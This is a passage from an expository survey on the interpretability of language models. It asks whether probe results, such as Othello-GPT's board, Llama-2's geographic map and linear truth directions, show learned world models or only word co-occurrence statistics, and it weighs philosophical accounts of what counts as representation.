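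Similar representations appear in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that they had learned very similar features of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on more than one set of rules. A probe for the classic game could steer a network's predictions about as accurately under a variant as under the classic rules.

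### One board model or many local rules

A network can encode the board accurately without computing it the way a person would. One neuron in Othello-GPT follows the rule "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules systematically. They tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree that applies at most four tests to each board. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons each detect a pattern that makes a move legal, such as a diagonal line of discs ending at a certain square.

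Singh and colleagues tested whether the network uses these neurons by switching off the ones that respond to one pattern. For squares outside the central 4×4 area, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore affect the move's probability, but in most positions other mechanisms kept it from falling that far.

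The network may not always need the whole board either. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often identified all the legal moves before the layer where their probe could read every square correctly. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Even then, editing the board representation changed the predictions as expected, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how such networks extrapolate from a small amount of new data, and found a bias towards the set of legal next moves. This suggests a network may treat two different boards as similar if they allow the same moves.

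The championship network shows the risk of relying on probe scores. Its nonlinear probe had an error rate of 9.4%, compared with 25.4% for the untrained network. But *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier tests by Vafa and colleagues in which a network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same position. It also produced mostly invalid games when the testers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games didn't have these problems, but Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

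Pair counts still cannot provide a large set of local rules. The rule about A4, for example, involves three squares and depends on which move came last. Othello-GPT therefore falls between the two sides of Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast, since it represents the board accurately but seems to compute that representation at least partly from hundreds of special cases.

### Linking words to scenes

Separating a property from the counts is harder in natural language, because researchers don't control which words appear together. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead measured the counts and checked how much they explain at each stage of training. They used transcripts of children's conversations that include descriptions of the scene. Every word had two unrelated tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech, so a network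 had to learn from the text that the two tokens for "book" belong together.

They tested networks on prompts such as a description of a child asking for a new book, followed by the spoken words "I love this". They then replaced the scene's "book" with another noun, such as "toy", and measured how the probability of the spoken word "book" changed. The grounding gain is

G = average of log [ P(spoken word | matching scene) / P(spoken word | other scene) ].

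If the probability is 0.20 with the matching scene and 0.02 with another, G is log 10, or about 2.3. Wu and colleagues calculated this gain for 100 common nouns, each in ten contexts. For each noun, they counted how many 512-token passages of the training text contained both tokens. At every checkpoint, they regressed the gain on the logarithm of this count.

In transformers, the regression's R² rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the grounding gain kept growing. The same happened in Mamba-2 and in transformers that received images instead of scene descriptions. Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain the later gains.

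But R² measures only how well counts explain the differences between words. Suppose a pair must appear in about 100 passages before a network learns it well. Early in training, the network has learned common pairs better than rare ones, so the counts predict the gains. Once every pair has appeared in more than 100 passages, the remaining differences come from other things and R² falls, even if the network learned every link from co-occurrence. In this experiment, the text offers no other obvious way to learn that the two tokens for "book" are related.

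Better evidence comes from how the networks use what they have learned. An older architecture, the LSTM, also learned the co-occurrence counts, with an R² that rose throughout training, but its grounding gain hardly grew. The transformers developed attention heads that carry information from the word in the scene to the position where the network predicts the spoken word. After 20,000 training steps, switching off these heads (about seven on average) raised the average surprisal, the negative log of the correct word's probability, from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of random heads gave 4.76. Co-occurrence counts can show that the two tokens for "book" go together, but not whether the current scene contains a book.

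### Truth and word association

"Oslo is in Norway" and "Nairobi is in Kenya" are true, but swapping the countries makes both statements false. The true pair and the false pair contain the same words, so a linear probe on averaged static vectors must give the two pairs the same total score. It therefore cannot score both true statements above both false ones.

Pair counts could help in another way. "Oslo" has a high PMI with "Norway" and presumably a low one with "Kenya", so a model could treat a statement as true if its words are strongly associated. Negation breaks this shortcut:

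| Statement | Strong association? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | Yes | Yes |
| Oslo is in Kenya | No | No |
| Oslo is not in Norway | Yes | No |
| Oslo is not in Kenya | No | Yes |

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that language models represent true and false statements separately along a linear direction, and argued that this direction represents something other than how likely a text is. Also in 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes failed to generalise. A probe that has learned only an association might work on one set of statements and fail on the next, so success on new kinds of statements is a more important test than success on the original set.

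Garg compared Marks and Tegmark's published probe scores with those of classifiers that saw only the words and letter sequences in each statement. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, the text classifiers were right 97% to 99% of the time, so high probe scores there show very little. But when trained on these statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifiers scored 49%, while the published probes reached 97%. When the training statements were about cities, with and without "not", and the test statements were negated translations, the text classifiers scored 50% and the probes 96% to 99%.

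The text classifiers started with no information about which words go together, so the first comparison doesn't rule out word association. The second is more informative because the training set mixed ordinary and negated statements. A probe that equated strong word association with truth would have misclassified either the ordinary or the negated statements.

### True statements beside other true statements

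A truth direction that doesn't come from word pairs may still come from other statistics of text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

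They tested the idea with sequences of only four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Germany Berlin". Otherwise both are random, as in "France Cairo Germany Tokyo". A model that has memorised the capitals can check the first pair to decide how confident to be about the second. With many possible attributes, this saves an average of

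−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the last token. The saving is 1 bit if half of the sequences are true, and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Pair counts link countries to their capitals, because "France" appears with "Paris" more often than chance predicts. But they don't show that the two halves are connected. Over the whole dataset, "Paris" appears with "Berlin" exactly as often as with "Tokyo", since the second subject is chosen independently. Even three of the four tokens don't show the connection. For example, after "France Paris", every final attribute is equally likely until we know that the second subject is Germany. The pattern exists only across all four tokens, so static word vectors cannot capture it.

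Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a one-layer transformer can detect the pattern. In a simplified version, the network learns to turn each token into the following signals:

France → (guess Paris) − (France), Paris → (France) − (guess Paris).

Attention adds the signals of the first two tokens. For "France Paris" they cancel. For "France Cairo" four signals remain, since "Cairo" contributes (Egypt) − (guess Cairo). If each signal has length 1 and they all point in independent directions, their sum has length 2. The network then normalises the activation by dividing it by its total length. If the rest of the activation, including the guess for Germany, also has length 2, the total length is 2 after a true pair and √8, or about 2.83, after a false one. After normalisation, the guess for Germany is therefore about 41% stronger for a true pair. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in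 their model, normalisation also makes true and false sequences linearly separable.

In experiments with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, a trained one-layer network memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on pairs of ordinary sentences, either both true or both false, went through the same two phases. When the four-token data contained no false sequences, the one-layer network never developed the separation.

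The evidence from real text and large models is weaker. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance predicts. But these labels record whether an event happened, so an article that correctly reports a cancelled strike would count as containing something false. Ravfogel and colleagues also showed that Llama-3-8B assigned the correct answer to a factual prompt 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a truth direction to the model's activations raised the probability again. The model therefore responds to the truth of nearby sentences, but it may only be continuing a pattern in the prompt. The test also doesn't show how the direction formed in training.

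In the toy model, "true" also means only "most common in the training data". If most texts repeated the same mistake, the network would learn it as the truth.

### Structure without shared next words

Researchers can also look beyond the usual counts by removing them from the task. Two contexts often have similar activations because similar words follow them. In a long text, however, almost every context is unique, so few contexts share any recorded next word. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines whether networks still group contexts by meaning when so few next words are shared.

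Zhao and colleagues' simplest artificial language has 800 examples, each with a unique number, a colour word and a shape word. For instance, the context "768 dark-red small-circle" has the answer "red-circle". There are eight possible answers. Earlier theory predicts that a fully trained network will place contexts with different answers equally far apart, with "red-circle" no closer to "red-square" than to "blue-star". Zhao and colleagues found this tendency late in training. Early in training, contexts that shared a colour or a shape were closer together, and in some networks the similarities matched the categories almost perfectly. Larger networks showed both stages more clearly.

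This removes shared answers but leaves other forms of co-occurrence. "Dark-red" appears in contexts for both "red-circle" and "red-square", so a table of word counts would also show that these two answers are related. Zhao and colleagues reproduced the early grouping with a simple model that ignores word order. The experiment therefore shows that networks can find categories without shared next words, but not that they can do so without any co-occurrence.

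The third language in the study is a harder test because the category of the next word depends on one earlier word, and brackets determine which one. The same words with different brackets can require a different category. Networks still grouped contexts by the correct category, but the grouping took longer to form and faded less, especially in narrow networks.

If a structure appears early and then fades, a probe on the finished network may miss it. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, which typically see most of their training text only once, whereas the artificial networks went through the same examples up to 10,000 times.

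### Tests that separate words from the property

Researchers can rule out averaged word vectors as an explanation by comparing sentences that contain the same words but differ in the property. For geography, they could invent a town and compare "Velmora lies 200 kilometres north of Bergen" with "Bergen lies 200 kilometres north of Velmora". The averages are identical, but Velmora should be at about 62 degrees north in the first case and 59 in the second. If a probe trained on real places gave those latitudes, word associations alone could not explain the difference. An untrained network also receives the words in order, so researchers need to run the same test on one.

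A second design holds out part of the structure, not just some of the examples. Li and colleagues removed a whole opening from the network's training data. Barenholtz removed continents only from the probe's training data, which tested whether the probe could extrapolate, not whether Llama-2 could. The truth probes were tested on subjects they were not trained on, where wording that predicts the answer in training no longer helps. A held-out set is most useful when a simple text classifier does no better than chance on it, as happened with the translations.

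Interventions test whether the network uses the information that the probe detects. They are most convincing when researchers know in advance exactly what should change. In Othello, for example, the rules determine every legal move on an edited board, even if no game could reach that board. Researchers have no such rules for how a model should behave after they steer it along an emotion or pain direction, so almost any change can look meaningful.

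A successful intervention doesn't show where a representation came from. Adding a "north" direction to the activation at "Bergen" might make a language model predict colder weather, but the model could have learned that direction from how often "Bergen" appears near words like "fjord".

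## Whether a statistical origin counts against a representation

Suppose Llama-2's map of the world comes entirely from which words appear together in text. Some people would conclude that it isn't a real map, and others that this is how a language model learns one. More probing can't settle the disagreement, because it is partly about what "represents" means. But a statistical origin mainly removes one kind of evidence for a representation. It doesn't show that the representation is absent, and it leaves open whether the model uses the structure.

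### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that we would have the same evidence even if a conclusion were false. Applied to latitude, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A probe can predict latitude from a language model's activations.
2. The same kind of probe can predict latitude from static word vectors, which contain only word associations.
3. Therefore, the probe's success doesn't by itself show that the model represents the world rather than word associations.

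Barenholtz draws only this modest conclusion. He explicitly denies having shown that language models lack internal models of the world. He also leaves open whether language models outperform static vectors because of richer word associations or because of something different in kind.

The second premise holds only to a degree, because static vectors reach only part of Llama-2's score, and the argument covers only that part. Barenholtz expects richer associations to account for much of the remainder, because that remainder consists mostly of sorting places into the right country. The static vectors for Wikipedia entities partly support this. They close most of the gap in R² on places, but they have the advantage that which place each name refers to is already identified.

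The stronger conclusion, that the model has no representation of the world, needs another premise. That premise could be that the model contains only word associations, which none of the experiments establishes, or that word associations can never amount to a representation of the world, which is a philosophical claim.

Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that a model has a map. If a high probe score is equally likely with or without one, seeing that score should leave our estimate at 30%. If the score is 95% likely with a map and 80% likely without one, our estimate should rise to about 34%. The score should lower our estimate only if it is less likely with a map than without one.

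For the same reason, failing to beat a null is evidence for the null only if a real representation would probably have beaten it. The probes for a chat user's age and gender could hardly have beaten the text classifiers, which were already almost perfect.

### The world behind the word counts

One reply to the argument is that the world affects which words appear together. "Ski" is common near "January" because much of the northern hemisphere has snow then. Karkada and colleagues write that language models develop "a form of perceptual grounding" from text alone, for example by arranging hues in a colour wheel. On this view, the second premise shows that static word vectors also represent the world a little.

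Grid cells, which help mammals keep track of where they are, have firing patterns that resemble a sum of a few waves. Karkada and colleagues argue that a network would form similar waves if it learned to predict an animal's next position from its past routes. If learning from statistics ruled out having a map, mammals might not have one either.

But an animal's statistics come from its own movements, whereas a language model's come from what people chose to write. Wikipedia's heavy coverage of the world wars bends the curve of historical years, and British spellings help a probe place towns in the east. The counts reflect both the world and the habits of the people describing it, so a representation's match with the world could be a by-product.

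Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, develops this worry. A structural correspondence pairs the parts of two systems so that relations in one mirror relations in the other. Such correspondences are easy to find. In one of Williams's examples, distances between states of a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog's brain doesn't represent the asteroids. A correspondence can also be inherited. If a model's vectors for colour words match how people use "turquoise" and "navy", and that usage matches the colours, then the vectors will match the colours too, even if the model never uses that match. Williams concludes that a correspondence supports a representation only if the system exploits it to succeed at some task.

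Other philosophers use different criteria for representation. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider theories on which representing something requires carrying information about it, and regard probing results as compelling evidence that language models carry such information. But if that were the only requirement, GloVe vectors would also qualify, so the representation claim would be true but not very interesting. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, asks what a language model stands for in the sense in which a scientific model stands for its target, and answers that it stands for a class of appropriate texts defined by the model's makers, not directly for the world.

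### Origin and use

Several accounts of representation say nothing about where a structure came from. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are jointly enough for an internal state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
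- The state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

A file of static word vectors meets the first condition but does nothing by itself. The same vectors inside a working network might meet all four.

An experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), which Yetman describes, illustrates the difference between how a model acquires a representation and how it uses it. They gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the distances between colours stayed the same. The model can hardly have seen these pairings in training, yet it scored 36%. When they assigned the names at random, it scored 13%. The model therefore used the relations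 between colours. It may well have learned those relations from how people use colour words, but it applied them to a task that no text had spelled out.

This experiment doesn't tell us whether the model relied on the structure of colours or the structure of colour words, because the two are so similar. Williams proposes testing cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the more common pairings, and see which change improves its answers more.

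What counts as an improvement depends on the model's task, which Williams derives from its training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków but most people went on writing "Warsaw". "Warsaw" would still be a success for a model trained only to predict text, but a mistake for one that human feedback had trained to give true answers. This difference matters for what the model represents. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets three criteria for representation, one of which is that an activation must be able to misrepresent the property. We can't say when an activation is wrong until we know whether it is supposed to match the world or the text.

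Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) carried out half of such a test. They took the activations of two older language models at city names and pushed them away from the values that a probe associated with the correct coordinates. The models became clearly worse at naming the city's country, while pushing the activations towards those values helped only slightly. Williams points out that they did not repeat the intervention with a structure based on word statistics, so we can't tell whether the models were using the activations' correspondence to coordinates or to word statistics.

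Even the full test would rule out only the particular statistics it used. "Canberra" probably follows "the capital of Australia is" more often than "Sydney" does, so a model could favor the real capital because of longer patterns in the text. If we widened the null hypothesis to include every regularity in text, it would no longer be an alternative to a world model, because keeping track of the world is one way to predict text. As Williams notes, a model imitating someone who is bad at geography might start with the true capital and then replace it with a wrong answer.

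### Testing for a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that researchers can test. For latitude, let w be a city, α(w) the text that names it, f₁ the part of the network up to some layer, and g a probe. The layer contains a world model of latitude if

g(f₁(α(w))) ≈ φ(w),

where φ(w) is the city's true latitude. There are two routes from a city to a number. We can look up the latitude on a globe, or we can run the name through the network and apply the probe. The two results should roughly agree. Both g and φ must be simple, so that the probe can't do all the work.

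Any successful linear probe passes this test, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define three further conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | Latitude in Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function gets the same result from the input data | Depends on what counts as the data |
| Emergent | No equally simple function gets it from the network's output | Depends on what counts as the output |
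| Causal | The represented value determines some aspect of the output | Probes can't show this |

The "learned" condition closely resembles the debunking argument. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg observe that co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography, and say more work is needed before Gurnee and Tegmark's maps count as learned.

However, Llama-2's input is a string of tokens, not a table of co-occurrences. A linear function of the tokens could memorise where Oslo is, but it would have no basis for placing a name made of tokens it wasn't fitted on. A linear function of static vectors can place such a name because an algorithm has compressed a corpus into the vectors. If "data" means the input tokens, even word2vec's map is learned. If it means the co-occurrence table, only the part of Llama-2's map that goes beyond the table is learned, and none of word2vec's is.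 The co-occurrence table is the right comparison for measuring what the network's layers add. But if the question is whether training on text can produce knowledge of geography, compressing the corpus is part of the achievement and shouldn't be subtracted.

The "emergent" condition excludes cases where the task requires the property, such as finding sentiment inside a network trained to report sentiment. Nobody trained Llama-2 to output latitudes. But its next-token scores are dot products with the final activation, and there are far more tokens than entries in that activation, so a linear function can generally recover the activation from the scores. If latitude is linearly readable from the final activation, it is also linearly readable from the full list of scores. Latitude would then fail the condition if the condition strictly excludes any property that is linearly readable from the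 output, though the reason has little to do with the task.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate the causal condition with a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether a review was positive. Fixing the neuron at 0 made the network write negative text, and fixing it at 1 made the text positive. The neuron determined the tone but not every character, which is enough for a partial causal model. A similar test for latitude would need an aspect of the output that should change predictably as a city's latitude increases.

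### Which errors a co-occurrence null can catch

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability claim can fail. A co-occurrence null helps with two of them:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Does a co-occurrence null catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with the sample or random seed, or comes from running too many tests | No |
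| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | No |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | It can reveal the problem but not solve it |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The measured quantity isn't what the claim is about | Often |

The null hypothesis is most useful when a measurement doesn't match the claim it is used to support. For example, a paper may claim that a network has worked out a map, when R² measures only how well a probe can read latitude. If word associations produce much of the same R², researchers need another measurement to test the claim.

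A misspecified probe can make the null look correct when it isn't. Linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT did no better than a simple summary of the moves, because black versus white was the wrong property to probe for. Someone who took that result as evidence for the null would have incorrectly concluded that the network didn't track the board.

Estimation error affects the null as well as the finding. A gap between a language model and static vectors could depend on which countries are in the test set, so researchers need to resample the countries or repeat the analysis.

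Non-identifiability is the hardest problem, and the paper illustrates it with a tiny network that has two redundant pathways. To adapt the example, suppose a model uses both word associations and a map to decide whether a city is in the north, and answers "north" if either one indicates north. The two agree for every real city. If we disable the map by fixing it at "south", every answer stays the same, because the associations are enough. The same happens if we disable the associations. Each experiment seems to show that the disabled part doesn't matter, although the model uses both.

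A different intervention shows that both the map and the associations are connected to the output. If we take a southern city and set only the map to "north", the answer changes. It also changes if we set only the associations to "north". We know in advance which interventions will distinguish the explanations in this small network. Finding them is still an open problem in large networks, where redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts.
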